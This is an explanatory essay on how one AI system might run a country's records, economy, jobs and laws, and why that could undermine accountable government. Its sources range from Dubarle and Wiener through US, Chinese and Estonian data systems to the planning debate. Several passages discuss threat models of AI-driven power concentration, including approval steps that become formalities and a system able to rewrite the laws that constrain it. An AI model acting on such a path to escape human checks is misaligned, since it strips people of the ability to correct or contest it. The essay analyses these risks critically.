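# One AI system running a nation's commerce, jobs and laws: what it would mean and why it might threaten accountable government

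## What would it mean for one AI system to run a country's commerce, jobs and laws?

An AI system that ran a country's commerce, jobs and laws would be a new form of government. One piece of software would keep records on the whole population, steer what firms produce and charge, assign people to jobs and set their pay, and change the law. No country has such a system, so most claims about it rest on theory, thought experiments and the narrower systems that governments and companies already run. For example, the financial-crime office of the US Treasury has used an AI program to look for money laundering since 1995, and tax agencies have spent decades automating their rules. Writers on the subject use the terms "government by algorithm" and "algocracy".

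In the extreme case, one AI system would control a country's commerce, jobs and laws. With information from all of these areas, it could in principle coordinate them with less waste, but the fear is that whoever commanded it would be accountable to nobody.

### What the system would do

Record-keeping comes first because the system's other functions depend on it. The system would hold entries on every person and firm, covering identity, address, household, employment, wages, taxes, purchases, health, property, licences and court cases. Records do not carry out decisions on their own, but a planner needs to know what is in the warehouses, an employer needs to know who can drive a forklift, and a lawmaker needs to know who would gain or lose from a new rule.

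The other three powers are powers to act. Steering production and prices means deciding how much flour the mills grind, which firms get materials and credit, and what goods cost. The strongest form is central planning, in which one centre makes these decisions for the whole economy. A weaker form leaves firms privately owned and steers them through taxes, licences and loans.

Assigning work and pay means matching people to jobs, setting their hours and wages, and deciding whom to promote or dismiss. Altering the law includes changing benefit rates, safety standards and the conditions of trading licences as well as acts of parliament, and officials change these rules far more often than legislators change statutes. The law also limits the other powers, for example by setting who may read which records. This is one reason critics worry about giving them all to one system.

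### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

The idea is almost as old as the computer. In October 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December *Le Monde* printed a review of it by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first articles in the general press on the new calculating machines. Dubarle wrote mostly about the machines themselves, then asked what a state might do with them.

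The French campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted Dubarle's reasoning in full in *Règne machinal* (2021). He argued that the new machines all gather data, work on a set problem until they solve it and, if necessary, carry out the solution. He also argued that economic life and public opinion show some statistical regularity. A machine could therefore collect information on production and the market, factor in average human psychology and the measures open to the government, and compute the most probable developments. From there, Dubarle imagined a state apparatus that covered all political decisions, a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine.

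He then used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to argue that a state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every game and the only coordinator of everyone else's decisions. Anyone who played against it would have to cooperate with its plan or face near-immediate ruin. The state could do this without violence, by predicting better than its opponents.

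Dubarle did not think such a system was close. One obstacle was the volume of information it would have to handle, which is a much smaller problem now than it was in 1948. The other was instability, because people react to what the government does and so change the rules of the game while the machine is computing. He pointed to the failure of the Gallup poll in that year's American presidential election. Faster computers do not obviously help with this second obstacle. He thought the predictions could hold only if most players stayed unaware while skilled players exploited them, or if most players agreed to defer to a few privileged leaders. He called this a lesson of cold mathematics, but his review contains no derivation, and the claim is better read as a thought experiment.

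Dubarle soon became less concerned with the subject. By September 1950, Triclot recounts, he was writing in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientifically effective government barely existed yet and that there was time to think about it. One system with every power over a country depends on the idea of a universal machine that can run any program. Triclot notes that Dubarle's 1948 review never quite reached that idea and instead listed separate families of machines for reading to the blind, sorting information, aiming anti-aircraft guns, running a postal bank and playing chess.

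Wiener answered in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he quoted the review at length. He feared that a person or a group would use machines like Dubarle's to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear that the machine itself would rule, because it was far too crude to have independent purposes. He added that leaders could do much the same without any machine, through political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if someone had designed them mechanically. He thought that groups of men on both sides of the Cold War already formed a governing machine of a sort, because they made policy by mechanical methods.

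Wiener's calm about the machine rested on what machines could do in 1950, so it is no reason to be calm about current AI. His fear of the people behind the machine never depended on how capable it was, so it still applies. He also warned that if the rules of chess are not fixed constraints in a learning chess machine, it may turn without notice into a machine that does some quite different task. The law could not be a fixed constraint on a system with the power to change it.

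### One database, one model, one operator

Wiener's Cold War example had no single machine, which shows how ambiguous the word "single" is. It can mean one database, where all the records sit in one place or officials have linked them so that one search reaches everything. It can mean one model, where the same trained AI does all the work, even if it runs as thousands of copies. Or it can mean one operator, the person or body whose instructions the system follows. A country can have any of these without the other two.

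Eleventh-century England had something like a single database, with one operator but no AI model. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) recounts that in 1085 William I required every property holder in the realm to declare what he owned, and royal agents listed it all in the Domesday Books. A country could also have a single database without a model or a single operator, such as a modern population register that tax offices, courts and city councils all consult, each under its own statute and none under the orders of another.

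In France around 1980, by contrast, records were spread across many separate files. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school for senior civil servants, wrote in *Le Monde* that the country had 120,000 automated files and that the average French person appeared in two hundred of them. Each administration saw one side of a citizen. In an article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, Kalfon worried about what would happen once someone joined the files up.

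A country could depend on one AI model that dozens of separate bodies direct. Suppose that every ministry, bank and court rents the same model from the same company, keeps its own files and gives the model its own instructions. This arrangement may not last, because all of these customers depend on the company. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), include among their routes to concentrated power the possibility that an actor controlling AI models on which governments depend could use that position to dictate terms.

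The United Arab Emirates is the nearest current case of one operator using many AI models rather than one. In April 2026 its cabinet announced that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision, would deliver half of government services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026). The cabinet directs the whole effort, but Hetarth Patel, an executive at the marketing-software firm WebEngage, said in Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026) that "this will not be one large AI system replacing government". He expected each ministry to run its own agents within a coordinated network. Patel does not speak for the government, but its later steps fit his description. In November 2026 it named 17 national and foreign partners for a shared platform called FedAI, which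 Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* describes as a way for government bodies to access a range of models and share solutions.

The operator probably matters most for accountable government. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI lets a single actor or a small group disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Their definition limits the number of actors but not the number of AI systems, so a dozen separate systems that all obey one person would satisfy it. A single system is the harder case because it combines one database, one model and one operator.

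### Advice, approval and execution

How much such a system matters also depends on how much authority it has. It may advise a person who then decides, make decisions that a person must approve, or make decisions and carry them out itself. Its authority may vary by area. For example, a country might let it set prices outright but only draft bills.

| Power | Advises | Decides, a person approves | Decides and carries out |
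|---|---|---|---|
| Production and prices | Forecasts a flour shortage and suggests a higher price | Sets a new price, which applies once an official signs | Changes the price in every shop overnight |
| Work and pay | Ranks applicants for a manager | Picks a worker to transfer, and waits for the manager's consent | Transfers the worker and adjusts her wage |
| Law | Drafts a clause for parliament to debate | Sends a finished regulation to a minister for signature | Puts the new regulation into force |

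Engineers have long graded automation this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts AI agents by the role left to the human user. The roles run from operator, who directs every action, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. "Operator" here means a hands-on user, unlike the operator of the single system, who might never touch it. The approver and observer roles correspond to the last two columns of the table.

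The approver's role is weaker than it sounds. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the agent turns to an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a particular step, and they list preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. Suppose a national system made a million decisions a day and an official spent one minute on each. The country would need about 2,080 officials doing nothing else for eight hours a day. With fewer officials, most approvals would be a formality, and the second degree of authority would turn into the third without anyone choosing it. An advisory system can gain authority in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, warns of over-reliance even at the first level of one of them.

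An observer has even less control. Feng and colleagues give this user only activity logs and an emergency off switch. Sources disagree about whether such agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues place two research systems at the observer level, Voyager and The AI Scientist, neither of which governs people. The disagreement may be about scope, since an agent can act autonomously within a narrow task.

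Governments are not always clear about which degree they mean. In April, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", which describes the third degree. By August, the slogan at the project's launch workshop for federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", as Huda Al Hashimi put it in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, made a more useful distinction in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thought 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones, but saw trust, governance and accountability as limits on fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

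### What accountable government requires

People use "accountability" to mean almost anything good in government. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, distinguishes accountability as a virtue that officials may have from accountability as a mechanism through which somebody can hold them to account. Of the two, a reader can check only for the mechanism.

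Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In accountable government, the actor is an official or public body, and the forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a given case. They range from fines and criminal penalties to a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and they include a forum's power to block or amend a decision. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

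This rules out treating openness or responsiveness as accountability in a country with the single system. Bovens considers transparency only a precondition, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will examine it. A complete public log of every decision would fall short if no court or parliament could demand reasons and act on them. If the system asked every citizen each morning what they wanted and mostly delivered it, it would be responsive, and people might well be content. It would still not be accountable in Bovens's sense, because that requires looking back at conduct, and consultation happens beforehand.

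If the actor is software, it can produce an explanation, and a forum with the right powers can overrule it or switch it off. But there is no forum if only the operator can switch it off. Software also has no office or liberty to lose, so most of the consequences on Bovens's list make sense only for the operator or some other person.

Bovens points out that landowners under William I had to account to the king, and that rulers came to account to citizens only over the following centuries. A government with full records on its people and no duty to explain itself would be closer to the older arrangement.

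### A worker and a petition

An invented case will help test the later arguments. A woman packs orders in a warehouse, in a country where one AI system runs commerce, jobs and laws. The system assigned her the job and sets her shifts and pay. A new pay rule lowers the basic hourly rate and adds a bonus for packing above a target. She thinks the rule is unfair to slower and older workers, so she writes a petition to restore the old one, posts it online and asks her colleagues to sign.

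The system's records on her include her address and household, her shifts, packing rate and sick days, her wages and taxes, her tenancy, her purchases and her medical file. They now also include the petition and the names of everyone who signed it. Apart from the pay rule, two laws directly affect her. One lists the grounds on which a worker can lose her job or have to move to another, and the other protects the right to petition. She hasn't broken either law, but the system can change both.

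## How complete could the records be, and what do they make possible?

Suppose forty of the packer's colleagues sign her petition, one of them as "J. Novak". Before the single system can do anything to this person, it has to identify which J. Novak in the country signed. Statisticians call joining entries about the same person or firm from separate databases record linkage. Most of what a government could do with full records depends on this step, and it goes wrong more often than people often assume.

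### How separate files become one

Records are easiest to link when they share an identifier. If the tax file and the hospital file both carry the same number for each person, software only has to match the numbers. This fails when someone mistyped the number, used someone else's or never had one.

Without a common number, the software has to use other fields, such as birth date and sex, to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, set out the standard method in 1969. For each field, the analyst estimates how often two entries agree when they belong to the same person and how often they agree when they belong to different people. If birth dates agree in 98% of true pairs and in 1 in 20,000 false ones, agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 19,600. Agreement on sex only about doubles them. The software multiplies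 these ratios together, links the pairs that score above one threshold, rejects those below a lower one and leaves the rest for a clerk to review.

In a country of 40 million adults, a surname and a birth date may not be enough to identify one person. If 1 adult in 1,000 has a given surname and 1 in 20,000 has a given birth date, then on average two strangers will share both with the person the software is looking for. Adding a postcode that 1 adult in 5,000 shares cuts the expected number of strangers to 0.0004. But this calculation assumes that surname, birth date and postcode are independent, and they aren't. Twins can share all three. Families from the same region often share surnames and settle near each other, so false matches are much more common in some communities than in others.

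The next step is to merge the files. If one file lists the packer at her old flat and another lists her at the new one, somebody must write a rule for which address to keep. Every office that uses the merged file then gets that address. If it is wrong, five offices have the same mistake, and their records seem to confirm each other.

Finally, the system could infer things that nobody recorded. The packer's purchases at a chemist, a drop in her packing rate and three absences on Tuesday mornings might suggest that she is pregnant or ill. The system could store its guess as another field beside her date of birth. If the guess is wrong, she may be unable to correct it because she may never learn that it exists.

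### What each kind of record reveals

Four sources would do most of the work in a system that ran commerce and jobs.

| Source | What an entry shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tax invoices | Seller, buyer, goods, quantity, price and tax | Unregistered trade, and usually the shopper's name |
| Payment systems | Who paid whom, when, how much and often where | Cash, and what the money bought |
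| Digital identity | Which service a person logged in to and when | People without an identity, and anything done offline |
| Employment registers | Employer, dates, wage and sometimes hours and occupation | Informal work, and how good someone is at the job |

Each source fills gaps in the others. A payment record shows that the packer spent 18.40 at a chemist at 17:52, and the chemist's till record shows what sold for that amount at that time. Digital identity reveals little by itself, but it gives the other records a shared number that makes them easy to link.

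Value-added tax makes invoices unusually reliable because the tax office can learn of a sale between businesses from two parties with opposite interests. A mill might like to hide a sale of flour, but the bakery that bought it wants the sale on file because it can reclaim the tax it paid only if it holds the mill's invoice. Shoppers can't reclaim the tax, so this check doesn't cover what they buy, and a government can track sales between businesses better than sales to consumers.

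AI can also read records that aren't organized in tables, such as letters, case notes, scanned forms and recorded calls. Suppose the state holds 50 pages of such records on each of 40 million adults, or two billion pages. At two minutes a page, reading them once would take about 33,000 clerks a full year, so in practice people read them only when a particular case comes up. Language models can read them all, and reread them whenever someone has a new question. They also make mistakes, and an error on one page in 200 would put ten million false statements into the merged file.

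The records could give a nearly complete account of the economic lives of people with registered jobs and bank accounts. They would contain much less about a cleaner who is paid in cash, and a system that treated her file as complete would draw wrong conclusions about her.

### The United States since the "information silos" order

In the 1960s American officials and economists proposed a National Data Center that would have combined data from many agencies, largely for statistical work. A federal district judge, Sooknanan (2026), recounts the history in a ruling in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. Carl Kaysen, a supporter, told a Senate subcommittee in 1967 that the centre would need some way to identify individuals, probably Social Security numbers. The public was outraged, Congress held hearings, and the proposal was abandoned.

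Congress then passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars federal agencies from disclosing personal records, even to each other, except in limited circumstances. One exception allows uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. In 1988 Congress required written agreements for computer matching between agencies, and added that nothing in the new law authorised a national data bank that "combines, merges, or links" their files on individuals. These laws stopped the central file, but the agencies kept collecting records. By 2025 their separate files were far larger than anything Kaysen had in mind, and joining them had become much cheaper.

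On 20 March 2025, in the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), President Trump told agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to authorise sharing and consolidation within and between agencies. They had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered this. The order also claimed "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data in third-party databases, and to all unemployment data and related payment records. Most of these commands apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", which leaves open how much the law allows. A bill of December 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into statute.

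Courts have closely examined one product of this policy, the expansion of a Department of Homeland Security system called SAVE. Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for certain benefits. For almost forty years, an official would typically use an immigration number to look up one person at a time in the department's own files. A second executive order in March 2025 called for a way to check voters' citizenship, and by May the department had connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most people born in the country.

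The D.C. Circuit appeals court's order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how a SAVE check now works. A state uploads a list of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. Homeland Security passes the list to the Social Security Administration, which compares each field with its own file and returns true or false for each. It also returns a yes or no on whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. The state then sees the results. If SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, it may tell the state to contact the voter, who may have to show proof.

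If a state supplies only part of a Social Security number and there is a match, the Social Security Administration sends the full nine digits to Homeland Security for its own records. This matters for larger systems because it shows that a query about a person can add to the information the department holds on them.

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and others sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled that the modified system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and noted that the agencies had launched it without the required public notice. The D.C. Circuit refused on 4 September to suspend her ruling. Three weeks later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court suspended it until the appeals end, over three dissents. The majority wrote that the challengers' claims "likely lack merit", according to CBS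 News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* traces this view to a 1996 statute that gives Homeland Security access to sensitive information. The system runs in the meantime, but the courts have not finally decided whether it is legal.

Other links are less visible. Reichmann also describes a separate "Interagency Data System" at the immigration service, which pools millions of Americans' Social Security numbers, biometrics, and tax, employment and medical records. *HHS Seeks To End Suit Over Aid Recipient Data Sharing* (Lee, 2026) reports that the health department is defending its sharing of personal information with Homeland Security in another pending suit. FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* recounts a former chief data officer's allegation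 that staff of DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, copied the Social Security master file to a cloud server without the standard protections. Nobody has proved this in court. If it is true, a handful of people could take the numbers that link almost all other records on Americans.

All this still falls well short of a single database covering the whole population. The links connect particular agencies for particular purposes, and judges have been able to demand reasons for at least one of them.

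### Invoices and credit lists in China, separate registers in Estonia

China has gone further on commerce. Its State Taxation Administration extended fully digital invoices to the whole country on 1 December 2024. A firm issues each invoice through the tax authority's platform, which numbers it and adds it to the buyer's and seller's digital accounts. The authority therefore has a record of the seller, buyer, goods and price as soon as the invoice is issued, whereas under an older system it would have had to wait for a monthly or quarterly return. For registered businesses, this is about as close as any large country has come to a live record of who sells what to whom.

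The official documents behind China's social credit system don't establish a single score for every citizen, although many foreign accounts describe one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) makes a weaker claim, describing the system in passing as one that classifies large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring". The State Council's 2014 plan called for better records of trustworthiness in government, business, society and the courts, and created no national score for individuals. The national catalogues that followed in 2021 list the kinds of information that public bodies may collect and the penalties they may apply. Much of the system concerns whether companies obey regulations. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, did award points to residents, and the payments firm Ant ran a commercial score called Sesame Credit, but these were separate schemes.

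The real system can still be harsh. The Supreme People's Court keeps a list of people who have failed to carry out court judgments, and anyone on it may be unable to buy a plane ticket or a seat on a high-speed train. Ticket sales require an identity number, so the seller's software only has to check that number against the list. A score would add very little to this, because linking one list to one everyday transaction is enough to restrict a person's travel.

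Estonia shows that a government can link records without pooling them. Every resident has a personal code, and since 2001 a data exchange called X-Road has let one agency query another's register over a secure connection. Different bodies keep the population register and the health records, and the Public Information Act forbids setting up a second database to collect the same data. Residents can also look up many of the queries made about them. Each new connection needs a legal basis and some technical work, so somebody can refuse at either point. But a single system with permission to query every Estonian register could obtain nearly as much information as one that held copies, so the protection depends mainly on who has permission and only partly on where the records are stored.

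### Old registers, new purposes

The permitted uses of data can change after the data are collected. Congress created SAVE to check benefit claims, and states now use it to check voters. That is a mild example, and two wartime cases were much worse.

The Netherlands had an excellent population register before the Second World War. Municipalities kept a card on each resident, listing religion, address and family details for ordinary administrative reasons. After the German invasion, Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of the registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and local offices could check those who did against the existing cards. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with roughly 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians give several reasons for the gap, including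 the type of occupation government, the landscape and the habits of Dutch officials, so the register cannot explain all of it. Dutch resisters did think the register mattered, and in March 1943 a group of them set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but they destroyed only part of the cards.

The American case involved the Census Bureau, which had promised confidentiality. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, in some cities down to the block, and the army used them in planning the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast. Documents published in 2007 by the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson show that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. This was legal because Congress had suspended the confidentiality rule in the Second War Powers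 Act of 1942. For decades before the documents were published, the bureau's defenders could say that it had handed over only totals.

The government needed approval from Congress for that suspension and got it within months of the attack, whereas the single system would not need such approval.

Current cases follow the same pattern with faster technology. Sania and colleagues examined six AI systems in six countries. One was Sfera, a facial-recognition system that Moscow introduced to make paying for the metro easier. According to reports they cite, by 2022 police had detained 141 residents for protesting after Sfera identified them. Some past protesters were arrested before major public holidays, when they had not yet done anything. In Xinjiang, a police platform called IJOP collects medical, utility and location data on Uyghurs and draws on a database of second-hand cars. Its cameras use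 advanced image recognition, but investigators found that the choice of whom to detain follows simple rules, which don't require a very capable AI if the records already exist.

These examples don't establish how often linked records become tools of repression. Sania and colleagues chose systems that fit a framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism and left the study of features that might prevent abuse for later work. The wartime cases are famous because they were terrible, while Denmark and Finland have kept detailed registers through decades of peace without anything comparable. The cases do show that the purpose for which a state collects data offers little protection once the people in charge, or their aims, change. In Venezuela, for example, the government used the names on a petition against the people who had signed it.

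### Why most of the people flagged would be innocent

Even a well-intentioned operator would face a statistical problem. Suppose that 4,000 of the 40 million adults are real targets, such as tax fraudsters or people planning violence. The system tests everyone's linked records, catching 99% of the targets and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everybody else, which is more accurate than most real tests.

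It flags 3,960 of the 4,000 targets, along with 0.1% of the other 39,996,000 people, or about 40,000. Only 9% of the roughly 44,000 flags are correct. An official who took "99% accurate" to mean that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty would be wrong about ten of every eleven people flagged.

The problem is that the targets are so rare. For even half the flags to be correct, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. A second test that is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently would clear all but 40 of the innocent people and keep about 3,920 of the targets. But linking records tends to destroy that independence. If both tests read the same merged file, a wrong address or mistaken identity that triggers the first will often trigger the second.

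Voter checks have the same problem, because noncitizens very rarely vote. AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026) reported that at least 25 states had run at least 67 million registrations through the new SAVE. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in a thousand, that would be around 67,000 people. The true rate is in dispute. The government told the courts that improper removals were rare, while Sooknanan found that some of the League's members had lost their registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens. The errors also fall unevenly, since someone who got a Social Security number as an immigrant and later became a citizen may still be listed in the Social Security file as a noncitizen.

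D. John Sauer, the government's top advocate, replied that SAVE "does not disqualify any voter" and only notifies the states, CBS News reports. A false flag does little harm if somebody then checks it properly, but people may not. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a targeting system called Lavender had picked out in Gaza, and confirmed only that the target was male. In the single system, the software that raised the flag might also assign the job or set the pay, with no separate office to notify first.

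### What linking does well

Linked records also do a lot of good. Since 2019 Estonia has used them to offer family benefits to new parents without waiting for an application. Once a birth is in the population register, the social insurance office works out what the family is due, and the parents confirm. This reaches people who would have missed the deadline or not known that the benefit existed. Denmark took its 1981 census entirely from registers, so people didn't have to fill in a questionnaire. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) defends consolidating records as a way to find waste, fraud and abuse. It would surely find some, for example if one office is paying a pension to someone whose death another office has recorded.

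These uses need much less than a complete file on everyone. The benefits office needs to know only that a child was born and who the parents are. If it gets a family wrong, the usual result is a mistaken offer, which is easy to correct. Statisticians need linked entries, but they can remove the names after linking them. In the case of the dead pensioner, officials need to know only whether he has died, and if the record wrongly says he has, he can prove that he is alive.

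Predicting who might be cheating is different, because it means searching everyone's records for a rare pattern. Amsterdam tried a version of this with SlimmeCheck, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. In testing, the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. The city dropped it after a series of bias audits. It could do so because it had tested the model in a pilot and let outsiders look at the results. No one outside the Chinese government can say that IJOP was tested and reviewed in this way.

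The benefits of linking records are therefore a strong argument for many narrow connections but a weak one for a single file that holds everything. To pay the packer correctly, a system needs her hours, her packing count and her tax details. It doesn't need her medical file or the names on her petition, which would be useful to the operator only for purposes other than paying her.

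## Could one system plan a national economy?

To plan the packer's economy, the single system has to decide how many boxes her warehouse gets, who makes the cardboard, how much electricity the cardboard mill uses, and whether someone else could put that electricity to better use. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner can make such decisions well. Computers have settled part of the argument by doing in seconds calculations that looked hopeless in the 1930s, but how a planner would get true figures is still unsettled.

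### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Many socialists in 1920 wanted the state to own all factories, land and machines. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises objected in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that such a state could not compare costs.

One of Mises's examples was building a railway. A tunnel through a hill might need more steel, while a track around it might need more land and labour. Tonnes of steel can't be compared directly with hectares of land, so a builder compares the two routes in money. The price of steel reflects what other buyers would pay for it, and a builder who can't make a profit at that price learns that others have a better use for the steel. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price and the planner can't tell which route is cheaper. Mises accepted that shops could still charge prices for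 consumer goods. He also thought that planners could manage in an economy where nothing ever changed.

His opponents could reply with the work of two Italian economists, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, who had shown before the First World War that an efficient socialist economy and a perfectly competitive market satisfy the same equations. In principle, a planner with all the data could solve them for the missing prices. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, argued in 1936 that the planner didn't need to solve the equations.

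In Lange's scheme, a planning board announces a price for every factory input. It orders managers to take those prices as given, choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board then raises the price of whatever runs short and lowers the price of whatever piles up.

In a simple example, bakeries want 160 − 4p thousand sacks of flour a week at a price of p per sack, and the state's mills offer 8p thousand. The board knows neither formula. It starts at a price of 10, sees the shortage, and adds 0.05 to the price for every thousand sacks short.

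| Round | Price | Bakeries want (thousand sacks) | Mills offer (thousand sacks) | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 120.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 12.00 | 112.0 | 96.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 12.80 | 108.8 | 102.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 13.12 | 107.5 | 105.0 | 2.6 |

The price approaches 13.33, at which bakeries want to buy as many sacks as mills offer, about 106,700. Each round removes 60% of the remaining shortage, and the board never has to solve an equation.

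But the scheme can fail if the board adjusts the price too sharply. Raising the price by 1 closes the gap by 12,000 sacks, so the board's multiplier has to stay below 1/6. If it uses 0.2 instead of 0.05, the price goes from 10 to 18, then to 6.80, then to 22.48, each time landing further from the price that would close the gap. The board can't work out a safe multiplier without knowing how strongly bakeries and mills react to price changes. If each round takes a month and demand shifts every few weeks, the board will also always be adjusting toward an outdated price.

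In the first week, somebody has to decide which bakeries go without 40,000 sacks of flour. A market gives the flour to whoever will pay most. Lange's board has no rule for deciding who gets it, and a bakery without flour can't supply its own customers. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, the economist Cottrell and the computer scientist Cockshott (1993) consider this a serious flaw in the scheme, although they defend planning.

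In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the discussion of economic planning had started from the wrong problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if a planner had all the relevant facts, but nobody does. Hayek's point, known as the knowledge problem, is that these facts are scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such facts go stale quickly, and they are useful only if someone who knows them can act on them.

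Hayek thought prices were a remarkably efficient way around this problem. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to a substitute, though hardly any of them need to know what happened. To get the same result, a central planner would have to find out what had happened, work out who could most easily do without tin, and send each of them an order.

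Computers help with some of the difficulties he raised much more than with others. He thought planners would have to rely on statistics, which lump together goods that differ in quality and location. That was reasonable in 1945, but a tax authority that receives every invoice as the seller issues it, as China's now does, can keep each sale separate. Computers help less with skills that people can't put into words, such as a baker's sense that the dough is ready.

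AI may help a planner least with facts that don't exist yet. Don Lavoie, an American economist who revived the Austrian case in 1985, argued that the planner's main problem is creating the relevant data, more than collecting them. A bakery may not know how much rye flour it would buy at a price of 9 until rye flour costs 9 and customers start asking for rye bread. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), a text on the website of the Austrian-school economist Jesús Huerta de Soto, argues that once economists assumed all the information was available and unchanging, planning looked like mere algebra, and they stopped asking how the planner would get the information.

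### From 1.5 million years to 17 minutes

Lange came to see planning as a set of equations to be solved. In an essay published in 1967, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and asked why planners shouldn't simply solve the equations by computer. Cottrell and Cockshott later calculated how long part of that computation would take.

The basic task is to work out how much of everything the economy must make to deliver a given list of final goods. This is complicated because goods are used to make each other. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, mining a tonne of coal takes 0.02 tonnes of steel for pit props and machinery, and the plan includes 100 tonnes of steel for bridges. The steel needs 50 tonnes of coal, the coal needs 1 more tonne of steel, that steel needs another half tonne of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the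 totals come to about 101.01 tonnes of steel and 50.51 tonnes of coal.

A real economy has far more goods. Cottrell and Cockshott used an estimate of 10 million for the Soviet Union. The textbook method of solving such a system takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of goods, or 10²¹. They calculated that this would take a fast machine of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. Approximating the answer in 20 rounds, as in the steel example, cuts this to about 3 years. They also pointed out that almost all pairs of goods have no direct link. Shampoo, for example, isn't used to make steel. If each product needs 100 others directly, and the computer skips the rest, the 20 rounds take 17 minutes. By the same arithmetic, a laptop that carries out ten billion instructions a second would finish in 20 seconds.

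This is a good answer to the objection that planning involves too many equations, but it doesn't answer Hayek. The planner still has to learn that steel takes half a tonne of coal, and that figure varies between steelworks and changes when somebody repairs a furnace. Cottrell and Cockshott don't address data gathering in this paper, but refer to their earlier proposal for a national network of cheap computers, with a spreadsheet in every enterprise and a standard code for every product. The planner would still depend on whatever figures managers chose to enter.

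Their scheme does respond to consumers. Workers earn certificates for the hours they work, and every product's label shows the hours of labour that went into it and its materials. Shops may charge more or less than the label to clear their shelves. If coats labelled at 10 hours sell out at 13 hours, the planners make more coats next time. The planners can learn what people want from what they buy, so this part of the scheme keeps something very close to a market.

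The two also answered Lavoie. They thought it baseless to claim that only capitalists can experiment, and suggested that society set aside a share of its labour for new products and methods. At least two separate agencies would award the money, so an inventor rejected by one could try another. This precaution is sensible, but a country run by a single AI system would lose it if the same model made every award.

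### OGAS

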